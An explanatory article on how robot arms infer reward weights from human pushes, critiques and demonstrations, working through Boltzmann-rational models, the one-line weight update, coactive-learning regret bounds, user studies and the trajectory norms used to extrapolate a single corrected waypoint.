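# Learning Reward Functions from Human Corrections and Critiques of Robot Behaviour

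## What corrections and critiques tell a robot

Learning from corrections is a branch of robot learning in which a person changes or judges what a robot does, and the robot estimates from this feedback what the person wants. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that scores each possible behaviour, with higher scores for behaviour the person likes better. With a good reward function, a robot can plan motions even in situations where nobody has corrected it. People seldom state their reward function, but they do push the robot's arm, mark part of its motion as bad, or complain that a cup is too close to the computer.

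Robot controllers long treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual scheme, the arm yields like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go, so anyone who dislikes the path has to keep pushing. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, argue that this wastes information, because people often push a robot on purpose when they see it doing something wrong. Since the robot chose its path as the best one under some reward function, a deliberate push is evidence that the reward function is wrong, and changing only the current motion leaves the mistake in place.

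### Coffee over a laptop

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee to its owner. The robot can already avoid obstacles, but it has no information on whether the owner minds coffee passing over a laptop or over the table beside it. Suppose the owner cares about the laptop but not the table. When the cup heads for the keyboard, the owner pushes the arm aside.

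The robot's motion is a trajectory, written ξ: the sequence of configurations it passes through from start to goal. Each configuration along the way is a waypoint. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as whether the cup is above the laptop, and adding up a feature over all the waypoints gives its feature count. With several features the counts form a list, Φ(ξ). The standard assumption is that the person's reward is a weighted sum of these counts:

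$$R(\xi) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\xi) = \theta_1\Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2\Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

The reward weights θ represent how much the person cares about each feature and whether they want more or less of it. Losey and O'Malley assume that the robot has the right list of features and lacks only θ.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the weights decide the route. It has three features (waypoints above the laptop, waypoints above the table, and metres travelled) and two owners, one in a hurry and one careful of the laptop.

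| Route | Above laptop | Above table | Metres | Reward for hurried owner, θ = (−0.1, 0, −1) | Reward for careful owner, θ = (−1, 0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | −1.3 | −4.0 |
| Detour | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The direct route is slightly better for the hurried owner and the detour is much better for the careful owner, although their weights differ in only one number. Multiplying all of an owner's weights by ten would not change which route is better for them, so the best route alone cannot fully determine θ.

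### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain given behaviour. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) contrast inverse reinforcement learning with behaviour cloning, which skips the reward and trains a model to copy what the person did in each situation. Copying is simple, but small errors add up and carry the robot into situations that the examples never covered. A robot with a learned reward can still use it to plan in those situations. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person corrects a robot arm to move closer to one table, and the arm then also moves closer to a second table further on.

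Inverse reinforcement learning classically learns from demonstrations, which are complete examples of a task. People often demonstrate a task to a robot arm by guiding it by hand, but good demonstrations are hard to give this way. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people guide a Franka Panda arm through three tasks on an electronics test board, then had the robot replay each recording, usually three times or more. Replays succeeded 88% of the time for picking up a peg, 83% for touching a contact with a probe and 58.1% for wrapping a cable. The choice of interface doesn't explain the failures, since all participants found hand guidance easier than a joystick or gestures, and it had the best success rate on the two harder tasks.

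Most errors were in execution, such as slipping grasps and poor alignment, and people seldom misunderstood the goal. A person guiding an arm with many joints has to watch its whole posture as well as the gripper, and a posture that completes one step can leave the arm badly placed for the next. A participant in *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* (2023) said, "Little hard to find the right angle." A robot that treats every detail of a recorded demonstration as intended will learn what the person wanted along with some movements that only reflect their difficulty guiding the arm.

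A person has less to get right when giving a correction. Losey and O'Malley require only that the corrected trajectory have a higher reward than the robot's own, so the owner can show a better route for the coffee without showing the ideal one.

### What each kind of feedback leaves out

| Feedback | What the owner supplies | What the robot has to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The whole motion, from start to goal | Which details mattered and which were slips |
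| Correction | A push away from the laptop, lasting a second or so | How the rest of the motion should change, and the reason for the push |
| Pairwise comparison | A choice between two complete routes | Why that route is better, and by how much |
| Good/bad critique | A label on the stretch above the laptop | What should have happened instead |
| Verbal critique | "Too close to the laptop" | How far is far enough, and what motion fits the words |

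Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write that demonstrations outline the whole task, while corrections deal with fine detail. A correction covers only a short part of the task, but unlike a demonstration, it can be compared with what the robot was doing when the person stepped in. A critique also refers to what the robot was doing, but it does not move the robot, so the robot must find a better behaviour itself.

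*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback in ten simulated environments and found that none was best in all of them. Descriptive feedback, which attaches scores or preferences to groups of similar situations, generally did best, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. A program generated all of this feedback from rewards it already had, so the comparison measures how much each kind can convey, not how well people would give it.

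### People as noisy choosers

To learn from any of this, the robot needs a model of how a person's wishes lead to their feedback. Assuming perfect choices would be fragile, since one slip of the hand could rule out the true weights for good. Most work assumes instead that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose an option with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward. If C is the set of options, the probability of choosing c is

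$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta R(c')}}$$

The number β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the better one.

If the owner is shown both coffee routes and β is 1, a careful owner picks the detour with probability 1/(1 + e^−2.6), or about 93%. A hurried owner, for whom the two routes are nearly equal, picks it about 48% of the time. Suppose the robot initially considers the two types equally likely, then sees its owner pick the detour. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that an owner of that type would make this choice, then rescales the results to sum to one. This raises the probability that the owner is careful from 50% to 66%. With β at 5 it would rise to 73%, and with β at 0 it would stay at 50%.

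*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within some margin of the best, and who is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. Economists derive the same formula in the models that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surveys, where people choose perfectly but partly for reasons the observer cannot see, so their choices only look random. The difference matters for robots because an odd push may be a mistake, or it may reflect something the owner cares about that the robot has no feature for.

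The formula also cannot distinguish strong preferences expressed clumsily from weak preferences expressed well, because it depends only on β times θ. The usual solution is to fix β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model and a fixed β as standard practice, but proposes adjusting β so that less trustworthy judgements count for less. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) objects that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats all demonstrations as equally informative, although people attend to different features at different times. It replaces the single β with a list of values across the features, and uses a separate list for demonstrations the robot has requested.

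### Choices from a set the robot cannot see

A comparison fits the Boltzmann model directly because both options are explicit. The options are less clear when somebody pushes the robot's arm or says a sentence. Jeon and colleagues proposed that nearly all feedback is a choice of this kind, often an implicit one, and called the idea reward-rational choice. To apply it, a designer has to specify the choice set, meaning everything the person could have done, and a grounding, which translates each option into robot trajectories so that it has a reward. For example, a person who switches the robot off could have done nothing instead. Switching it off translates into the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing translates into the trajectory the robot had planned. The person evidently preferred the robot to stand still.

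The choice set for a demonstration is every trajectory the person could have shown. The choice set for a correction is every push they could have given, and the grounding turns each push into an intended trajectory, the whole motion the person is assumed to have had in mind. A spoken instruction is a choice among things the person might have said, and the grounding turns it into all the trajectories that fit the words. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but treating the instruction as a choice captures some common sense, because a person who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. For praise and blame, Jeon and colleagues translate "good" into what the robot did and "bad" into what the person had expected it to do, since experiments have found that people judge a robot against their expectations.

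Once all feedback has the same form, the robot can multiply the probabilities together, so a push and a remark can inform the same estimate. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this framework, with linear rewards, to feedback that includes demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. The sum over a large choice set is hard to compute, so practical systems may resort to a finite set of states, linear rewards or random sampling, each with drawbacks, as *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out.

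The larger difficulty is that someone has to guess the choice set. Even for a single push, it is reasonable to assume either that the owner chose between the robot's trajectory and the improved one, which is how Metz and colleagues train on corrections, or that the owner chose among all possible pushes. The robot learns more under the second assumption, which treats the owner as having also rejected every harder and softer push, but it can also learn something false.

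Suppose the owner's push takes the cup from three waypoints above the laptop to two, and the owner can't reach far enough to move it further. This example ignores path length and keeps β at 1. The robot starts by giving equal probability to a laptop weight of −1 and to an owner who does not care. If it correctly assumes that the only options were this push and no push, the probability that the owner cares rises to 59%. If it wrongly assumes that the owner could also have pushed the cup clear of the laptop, that probability falls to 26%, because an owner who cared would then probably have pushed harder.

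In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) study this problem with another cup of coffee, which a user cannot keep level with a joystick. The robot has to infer whether the user tilted the cup on purpose or could do no better. They prove that, if the person always picks the best option available to them, a robot that overestimates the set of options can at worst become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it can at worst learn nothing. They therefore advise underestimating the set when in doubt, and their method compares each demonstration only with noisier or simpler versions of itself. When ten students taught a robot arm three tasks that the controls kept them from demonstrating properly, this method recovered the intended rewards more accurately than one that assumed the students could have shown any trajectory.

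Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, suggest the opposite, that the robot should assume a large choice set. They simulated people steering around lava in small grid worlds, gave the robot wrong choice sets, and measured regret, here the reward lost compared with a robot that had the right set. Regret was highest when the robot's set and the person's real set each held options the other lacked, and only the robot's set included the best option. Median regret was zero in that case, but the mean was 2.059 because in a few runs the person's path was the worst one in the robot's set and the robot concluded that the person liked lava. Assuming a large set makes this kind of mismatch less likely.

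Their own figures narrow the disagreement. When the robot's set was too large but the person could still reach the best option, the error did no harm on average (mean regret −0.04). When the person could not reach the best option, mean regret was 0.228. Jonnavittula and Losey's students could never reach it, and the same is probably true of anyone pushing a many-jointed arm in the middle of a task. The smaller set therefore looks like the safer guess for physical corrections.

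Even with the right choice set, the robot has to interpret the owner's push. The hand touched the arm at one moment, so the robot has to infer the rest of the route the person meant. It also has to infer which preferences the push reveals. The detour clears the table as well as the laptop, and an owner who cared only about the table, with θ = (0, −1, −1), would choose it 83% of the time, compared with 93% for the careful owner. Finally, the robot has to judge how sure to be about each preference. After one push, it may have good grounds for avoiding the laptop but hardly any for avoiding the table. A covariance matrix can represent that difference because it records how uncertain each weight is, which a single best guess at θ does not.

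## How one push changes the reward estimate

The spring-like behaviour of an arm under impedance control comes from a short formula. A simple version of the controller applies the joint torques

$$u_r = K(q_r - q) + B(\dot q_r - \dot q)$$

where q is the arm's configuration, q_r is the planned configuration at that moment, and K and B set the stiffness and damping. The further the owner holds the cup from the plan, the harder the arm pulls back. If the stiffness were 200 newtons per metre, holding the cup 10 centimetres to one side would take a steady 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, until the cup had passed the laptop.

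Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, keep this controller but use each push to update the robot's estimate of the reward weights. The robot then replans with the new weights while still carrying the cup. If the estimate never changed, their method would be ordinary impedance control.

The spring is still useful in the learning version. Losey and colleagues replan the whole trajectory from start to goal, even though the robot no longer needs the part it has already covered. If each new plan began wherever the person had pushed the arm, the spring would never stretch and the person would feel no resistance. The resistance lets the person feel where the robot now plans to go and decide whether to push again.

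### A decision problem with hidden weights

Bajcsy and colleagues start by asking what the best possible response to a push would be. They describe the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The state consists of the arm's positions and velocities, x, which the robot can measure, and the weights θ, which it cannot. The robot acts by applying torques u_r. The person's torques u_h are observations that carry information about θ. The reward at each moment is

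$$r = \theta \cdot \phi(x) - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

where φ(x) holds the feature values at that moment, which add up to the feature counts Φ over a whole trajectory. The second term penalises human effort, so a robot that relies on its owner to steer scores badly.

An observation model connects the push to the weights. It is the Boltzmann-rational model again, applied to torques:

$$P(u_h \mid x, u_r; \theta) \propto e^{Q(x,\, u_r + u_h;\, \theta)}$$

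Q is the total reward from this moment on if the robot's and the person's torques act together now and the robot behaves optimally afterwards. Treating pushes as disturbances amounts to replacing this model with a uniform distribution over pushes. Every push is then equally likely whatever the person wants, so the robot learns nothing from a push.

Solving the POMDP would give the best response to every push, but nobody can do it in the milliseconds or seconds the robot has to respond. For a seven-joint arm, the state includes seven positions, seven velocities and one hidden number per feature, all of which vary continuously. Losey and colleagues point out that solvers of the time could not find exact solutions within a second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state.

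### From the full problem to a one-line update

The first simplification separates estimation from control. The robot acts as if it will learn θ exactly at the next time step, an approximation known as QMDP. This leaves two easier problems, which are choosing good actions given the current belief about θ and updating that belief by Bayes' rule when a push arrives. However, the robot never acts in order to learn about θ. A robot using a full POMDP solution might move the cup slightly to one side early on to see whether the owner objects, but under QMDP the information from such a move has no value.

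Even the separate jobs are too slow if the robot has to compute Q for every possible θ, so Bajcsy and colleagues replace policies, which give an action for every state, with single trajectories. For control, the robot plans the trajectory ξ_r with the highest estimated reward and tracks it with the spring. For estimation, it turns the push into an intended trajectory ξ_h by spreading the deformation along the planned path, in a shape fixed by the choice of trajectory norm. The observation model now concerns whole trajectories:

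$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi_h) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}}{\int e^{\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi) - \lambda \lVert \xi - \xi_r \rVert^2}\, d\xi}$$

People choose trajectories with high reward, but large changes cost them effort.

Maintaining a full belief over several continuous weights still takes a lot of computation, so the robot keeps only the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable set of weights given the prior and the pushes so far.

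That leaves the integral in the denominator, which runs over every trajectory the person could have wanted. Laplace's method replaces the exponent with a quadratic curve around the robot's own trajectory, which turns the integral into a Gaussian one with a known answer. After this step the model becomes

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) \approx e^{\theta \cdot (\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$$

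The approximation is most reliable for weights near the current estimate, because the planned trajectory is at a peak of the reward under that estimate.

The prior is a bell curve around the robot's initial weights θ⁰, with variance α. Taking logarithms and adding up the pushes, the MAP estimate is the θ that maximises

$$\sum_t \theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert \theta - \theta^0 \rVert^2$$

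The effort penalty has disappeared because it does not depend on θ. Setting the gradient to zero gives θ = θ⁰ + α Σ(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)), so each new push adds one term to the running estimate:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\text{corrected}) - \Phi(\text{original})\big)$$

A feature's weight goes up if the corrected trajectory has more of that feature than the original, and down if it has less. The number α acts as a step size, but it comes from the prior, so a designer who distrusts the initial weights should choose a large α.

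The last approximation also changes how the robot learns. With the exact integral, the gradient would compare the corrected counts with the average counts over the trajectories the person could choose, weighted by their probability under the model. The approximation replaces that average with the robot's own counts. As a result, even a weak push that increases the distance from the laptop can never lower the weight on that distance. This removes the risk that a robot with too large a choice set will interpret a short push as indifference. However, the update no longer depends on how well the current weights already explain the push, so the same change in counts always produces the same change in weights, no matter how many pushes came before. The estimate also never becomes more certain, because multiplying the approximated likelihood by the prior gives a shifted bell curve with the same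 variance α.

### One update with numbers

Suppose the coffee robot has two features, clearance from the laptop and directness of the route, each scaled from 0 to 1. Its planned route has counts (0.2, 0.9). The owner pushes the arm aside, and the resulting intended trajectory has counts (0.6, 0.7). The difference is (+0.4, −0.2), so with α = 0.5 the weights change by (+0.2, −0.1). If they started at (0.1, 0.5), they are now (0.3, 0.4).

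| Route | Clearance, directness | Estimated reward before the push | Estimated reward after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.2, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Corrected | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Wide detour | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

One push is enough here to make the corrected route look better than the planned one. The update always raises the corrected route's estimated reward relative to the planned route's, by α times the squared length of the difference in counts, which here is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The corrected route started 0.06 behind, so with α below 0.3 the robot would have kept its old route and the owner would have had to push again. With a very large α, an accidental nudge could overturn weights that were right.

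The robot replans with the new weights, so it does not have to follow the corrected route and may find one that is better than all three in the table.

The rule also lowered the weight on directness. That is reasonable if the owner accepts a longer route to protect the laptop, but the rule would also have treated an accidental tilt of the cup as a preference. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) notes that dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's distance from the table edge, path length and posture. For this reason, a later variant of the rule changes only one weight per push.

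### The same rule in coactive learning

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) had already derived the same mathematical update, starting from web search, in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*. In coactive learning, a system proposes something, such as a ranking of search results, and the user returns something a little better, though not necessarily the best. Their algorithm, the preference perceptron, starts with all weights at zero and proposes whatever scores highest. It then adds the features of the user's version to the weights and subtracts those of its own, which is the robot's update with α = 1. Bajcsy and colleagues derived the update from a model of a person pushing an arm, and they acknowledge that it matches the earlier rule if the corrected trajectory is the original with one waypoint moved.

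*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) had already applied the perceptron to robot arms. Users watched proposed trajectories in a simulator, then either picked a better one from a ranked list or moved a single bad waypoint. On Baxter, a two-armed robot, they could move the waypoint by grasping the robot's wrist. The robot used what it learned for its next proposal, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues' robot changes course mid-motion.

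Jain and colleagues also compared the perceptron, which treats a correction only as an improvement, with a version of maximum margin planning, an older method that treats each correction as the best possible trajectory. Experts had rated thousands of trajectories from 1 to 5. Over twenty rounds of feedback on grocery checkout tasks, the perceptron's top-ranked trajectory averaged 89% of the best available trajectory's rating, compared with 45% for the older method. On household tasks, the averages were 85% and 54%. The older method's training data contained many contradictions because the method treated partial corrections as ideal.

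#### A guarantee, and its condition

Coactive learning also comes with a guarantee. Write θ* for the person's true weights and R for the largest possible length of a list of feature counts. Suppose each correction closes, on average, at least a fraction κ of the gap in true reward between the robot's trajectory and the best one. After N corrections, the expected average regret is then at most

$$\frac{2R\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{\kappa\sqrt{N}}$$

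so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and four times as many corrections halve the bound.

The proof is short. The robot always proposes the trajectory with the highest estimated reward, so the corrected one never scores higher under the current weights. Each update therefore points sideways or backwards relative to the weights the robot already has, and after N updates the list of weights has a length of at most 2R√N. But the product of these weights with θ* equals the sum of all the true improvements the person has made. Since a product of two lists cannot exceed the product of their lengths, the improvements add up to at most 2R√N‖θ*‖. The average improvement left for the person to make must shrink, and the regret is at most 1/κ times that improvement. (The robot usually starts from non-zero weights, which adds a term that fades even faster.)

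The condition only requires corrections to help in expectation, so individual corrections can make things worse. Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this for search, using records of students answering questions with Google. Moving the results a student had clicked to the top of the list improved the ranking for about 60% of queries and worsened it for about 10%. If corrections consistently fall short of the condition, for instance because people always pull the arm towards their own body, the bound gains an extra term that more corrections do not remove.

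Two further conditions are harder to meet with a robot arm. First, the trajectory the robot constructs from the push has to be better, so a sensible push can fail if the robot extends it badly. Second, the proof requires the robot to find the best trajectory under its current weights, but Losey and colleagues use local optimisation, which can miss it.

The guarantee is weak for the first few pushes. With R and ‖θ*‖ both equal to 1 and κ equal to one half, the bound after five corrections is 1.79, close to the largest possible regret of 2. The bound falls to 0.4 after a hundred corrections, which is more than most owners of a coffee robot would make.

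Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√N rate in general, but their worst case introduces a new feature in every round. Faster learning is possible when the number of features, d, is fixed. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) gives an algorithm whose expected total regret stays below a constant multiple of √d, however many rounds there are. However, the constant is about two million, the computation grows very quickly with d, and the person has to return the best possible option every time. A follow-up, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026), allows for imperfect choices. It bounds the total regret relative to the person's choices by a constant multiple of √d + d^(1/4)√D, where D is the total reward by which those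 choices fell short of the best ones. If every push falls short by a similar amount, D grows in proportion to the number of pushes and the bound again grows like √N. The newer theory therefore helps most when people correct almost perfectly, which people pushing a moving arm seldom do.

### Simulated pushes

Losey and colleagues tested the effect of these approximations by simulating a robot carrying a cup across a two-dimensional world to a person who wanted it kept close to the table. One weight was unknown, and its true value was 1. They compared the one-line update with the full QMDP solution, which they could compute only because they restricted the weight to 0 or 1. The simulated person guided the cup back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far.

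The QMDP robot learned faster and had less regret than the robot using the update, but both did far better than impedance control. When the simulated person instead followed the robot's model of human behaviour, normalised regret was 0.62 for the update and 0.55 for QMDP. Losey and colleagues call the difference negligible next to the gap between either method and impedance control.

That is fair for this task, but the task favoured the update because there was only one weight to learn and α was set so that both methods would reach the same estimate after the first push. QMDP is itself an approximation, so the comparison also can't show what the robot loses by never seeking information.

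A second simulation compared learning a reward with a simpler alternative, in which the robot adopts the deformed trajectory as its new plan. The cup's planned path passed over a laptop. The deforming robot changed its path a little with each push, and the changes accumulated, but it didn't infer a reason for them. The learning robot used the same deformations as evidence about the reward weight for the laptop and replanned the rest of the motion. After four corrections, it avoided the laptop by itself. Learning took fewer corrections and less human effort than deforming.

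### Ten people and a robot arm

In the 2017 study, ten people with technical backgrounds from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with a seven-joint JACO2 arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, held it too high above the table in another, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each motion lasted 15 seconds. The robot's reward had one feature for velocity and one for the fault in that task, and the second feature started with the wrong weight. Everyone did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control, and the order of the two methods varied between people.

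Learning reduced the total force people applied (F(1,116) = 86.29) and the time they spent pushing (F = 75.52). It also brought the cup's motion closer to the desired behaviour (F = 21.85). An F value compares the difference between conditions with the variation inside them, and all three results had p-values below 0.0001. Participants also rated both robots on seven-point scales, on which higher is better:

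| What participants rated | Impedance control | Learning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what they wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| The robot needed little correcting | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| The robot worked with them | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

Predictability did not improve. One participant said the robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about", but another said it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard enough push. This fits how the method works, because a planner can jump to a quite different route once the weights pass a threshold, as they did in the coffee example, whereas a spring responds in proportion to the force.

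The other effects were large partly because the study compared the learning robot with an impedance-controlled one, which could not retain anything from people's pushes. The study gives strong evidence that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them. It did not include a robot that only deformed its path when pushed, so the evidence comparing learning with deformation alone comes only from simulation.

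### Assigned objectives

Bajcsy and colleagues chose the true weights themselves rather than have participants teach the robot their own preferences, because they expected those preferences to differ and could not observe them directly. Before each task, they showed participants the robot's original trajectory and the desired one, then told them to get the desired behaviour with as little intervention as possible. They needed known weights to measure how far the robot's motion was from the right one.

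This choice makes the robot easier to teach than it would be outside the laboratory. The desired trajectory was the best one under a reward the robot could represent, so the study could not reveal cases where people want something that no weighting of the features describes. Participants had also just seen the desired path and could push the arm towards it, whereas an owner worried about a laptop may have no particular path in mind and may stop pushing as soon as the cup looks safe enough. Participants also knew that the robot was wrong. At home, people first have to decide whether a fault is worth correcting, and someone who lets a small fault pass gives this robot no evidence, because without a push the corrected and original counts are the same. The survey's question about how "I wanted" the task done also referred to a preference supplied by the experimenters.

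Jain and colleagues let people use their own standards. Five students each trained Baxter on ten grocery tasks, stopping when they were satisfied, which took about five and a half minutes per task. They then scored the resulting trajectories from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.8 to those they had trained themselves and about 3.6 to those the others had trained. Each student's two scores differed by 0.6 on average, but two of the five preferred the others' trajectories to their own. With so few people, this could mean that people have similar tastes in how groceries are moved, or that the students stopped before the robot had learned how their tastes differed. Without a known objective, it is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right.

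Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, uses a larger and more natural dataset of 876 corrections from 120 people, who supervised a seven-joint arm in pick-and-place tasks and decided for themselves when to step in. The method still assumes only that a correction is better than what it replaces. It also learns from the moments before the person intervened, assuming that the person saw the robot's behaviour as getting steadily worse. Since nobody can observe what people value, Wang tests the learned values indirectly by using them to infer where the object should go and to predict when a person will step in. Values learned from the moments before an intervention predicted its timing with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for values learned from the corrections alone.

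The same data cast some doubt on the weighted sum that the 2017 method is built on. When Wang compared corrected and planned motion moment by moment, the goals inferred with a linear value function had an error of 1.57, measured as divergence from the true goal, while those inferred with a small neural network had an error of 0.07. Learning how much someone minds coffee near a laptop is a different problem from inferring where an object should go, and a linear reward may still suit it if the features are well chosen. But Bajcsy and colleagues' study could not have exposed this kind of failure, because the objectives it gave participants were linear too.

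## Extrapolating from one corrected point to a whole motion

The weight update compares the feature counts of two complete trajectories, but a person who corrects the arm shows the robot only one point of the trajectory they want. If the planned motion has 101 waypoints, the person has moved one of them. The robot has to guess where the other 100 should be before it can compute the feature counts, so every change in the weights depends partly on that guess.

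Jain and colleagues assume that the person wanted to change only the corrected point. This is reasonable for paths from planners that join a few widely spaced waypoints. On a smooth trajectory with many waypoints, the same assumption makes the arm jump out to the corrected point and back within two time steps. *Learning from Extrapolated Corrections* (Zhang and Dragan, 2018; presented at the robotics conference ICRA in 2019) argues that people correcting a smooth motion probably don't want this jump. The jump may not be much of an improvement if the person also cares about smoothness. Bajcsy and colleagues had instead spread the change along the path. Zhang and Dragan show that both guesses are solutions to the same problem under different measures of distance, and they test which measure works better.

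Their robot learns only between motions. It shows the person a whole trajectory. The person picks one waypoint and moves the arm to a better configuration, and the robot then updates its weights and plans again. All weights start at zero.

### The closest trajectory through the corrected point

Zhang and Dragan treat the planned trajectory ξ_r as the robot's current estimate of the motion the person wants, and the correction as one new data point. The intended trajectory ξ_h should fit the new point and otherwise change as little as possible:

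$$\min_{\xi_h}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert_A^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \xi_h(t) = \bar q_t,\quad \xi_h(0) = \xi_r(0),\quad \xi_h(T) = \xi_r(T)$$

Here t is the moment the person corrected, q̄_t is the configuration they chose, and 0 and T are the start and end of the motion. The matrix A defines the trajectory norm. If δ lists the changes at all the waypoints, its squared length is δᵀAδ, so A determines which changes count as small.

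The solution comes from adding a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint and setting the gradient to zero. This shows that A(ξ_h − ξ_r) must be zero everywhere except at the start, the corrected moment and the end. Multiplying by the inverse of A gives

$$\xi_h = \xi_r - A^{-1}(\gamma, 0, \dots, 0, \lambda, 0, \dots, 0, \kappa)^\top$$

where γ, λ and κ take whatever values satisfy the constraints (this κ has nothing to do with the fraction κ in the regret bound). The change is therefore a mixture of three columns of A⁻¹. The column for the corrected moment spreads the correction along the path, and the columns for the start and end cancel any movement this would cause there.

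The idea comes from work on reusing demonstrations. In *Movement Primitives via Optimization*, Dragan, Muelling and colleagues (2015) adapted a demonstrated motion to a new start or goal by finding the closest trajectory with the new end points. They proved that Dynamic Movement Primitives, a common way of storing and adapting demonstrated motions, already do this when distance is measured with one particular norm. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that motion planners such as CHOMP often use the same norm. Zhang and Dragan keep the end points fixed and put the new constraint in the middle of the trajectory.

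The same matrix appears when the robot measures a force and not a new position. Losey and colleagues compute

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

where U_h contains the person's push at the current moment and zeros at all others. The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength bends the path, and the designer has to choose it. Zhang and Dragan do not need μ, because the person has put the arm exactly where it should be.

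### Norms and the shapes they produce

If A is the identity matrix, the norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, which adds up the squared changes at the waypoints. Moving any other waypoint increases the distance, so the closest trajectory moves only the corrected waypoint. Jain and colleagues make this assumption.

The velocity norm measures how much the change varies from one waypoint to the next. Its matrix has 2 on the diagonal, −1 beside the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. A sudden jump has a larger norm than a gradual bend under this norm, so the correction shrinks linearly towards each end of the trajectory.

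For the Gaussian kernel, the designer specifies A⁻¹ directly. The entry linking waypoints i and j is proportional to

$$e^{-(i-j)^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

so the influence of a correction falls off with distance in time. The width σ sets how far it reaches. With a narrow kernel the distant parts of a long trajectory hardly move, whereas the velocity norm always spreads the correction all the way to both ends.

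Take a trajectory with five waypoints, and suppose the person raises the middle one by 1. For the velocity norm, the middle column of A⁻¹ is (0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5), and the first and last columns add up to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting half of that sum from the middle column gives (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), which leaves both ends in place and raises the middle by exactly 1. The same calculation for other norms gives these changes:

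| Norm | Change at the five waypoints |
|---|---|
| Identity | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | (0, 0.14, 1, 0.14, 0) |
| Velocity | (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | (0, 0.54, 1, 0.54, 0) |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | (0, 0.68, 1, 0.68, 0) |

The identity norm's spike and the velocity norm's tent are each the smallest change under their own norm. The spike has a squared Euclidean length of 1, compared with 1.5 for the tent. Under the velocity norm, the spike's squared length is 2 and the tent's is 1.

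These matrices link moments in time but not joints, so the robot spreads each joint's change along the path separately. If the person twists the wrist while moving the cup sideways, the twist spreads too.

### From the shape to the weights

Suppose the five waypoints take the coffee cup past a laptop that lies beside the middle three, and the owner moves the third waypoint one unit farther from the laptop. The laptop feature is the sum of the sideways distances from the laptop at those three waypoints. This sum rises by 1 under the identity norm and by 2 under the velocity norm. With a step size α of 0.5, the same correction therefore raises the laptop weight by 0.5 under the identity norm and by 1.0 under the velocity norm.

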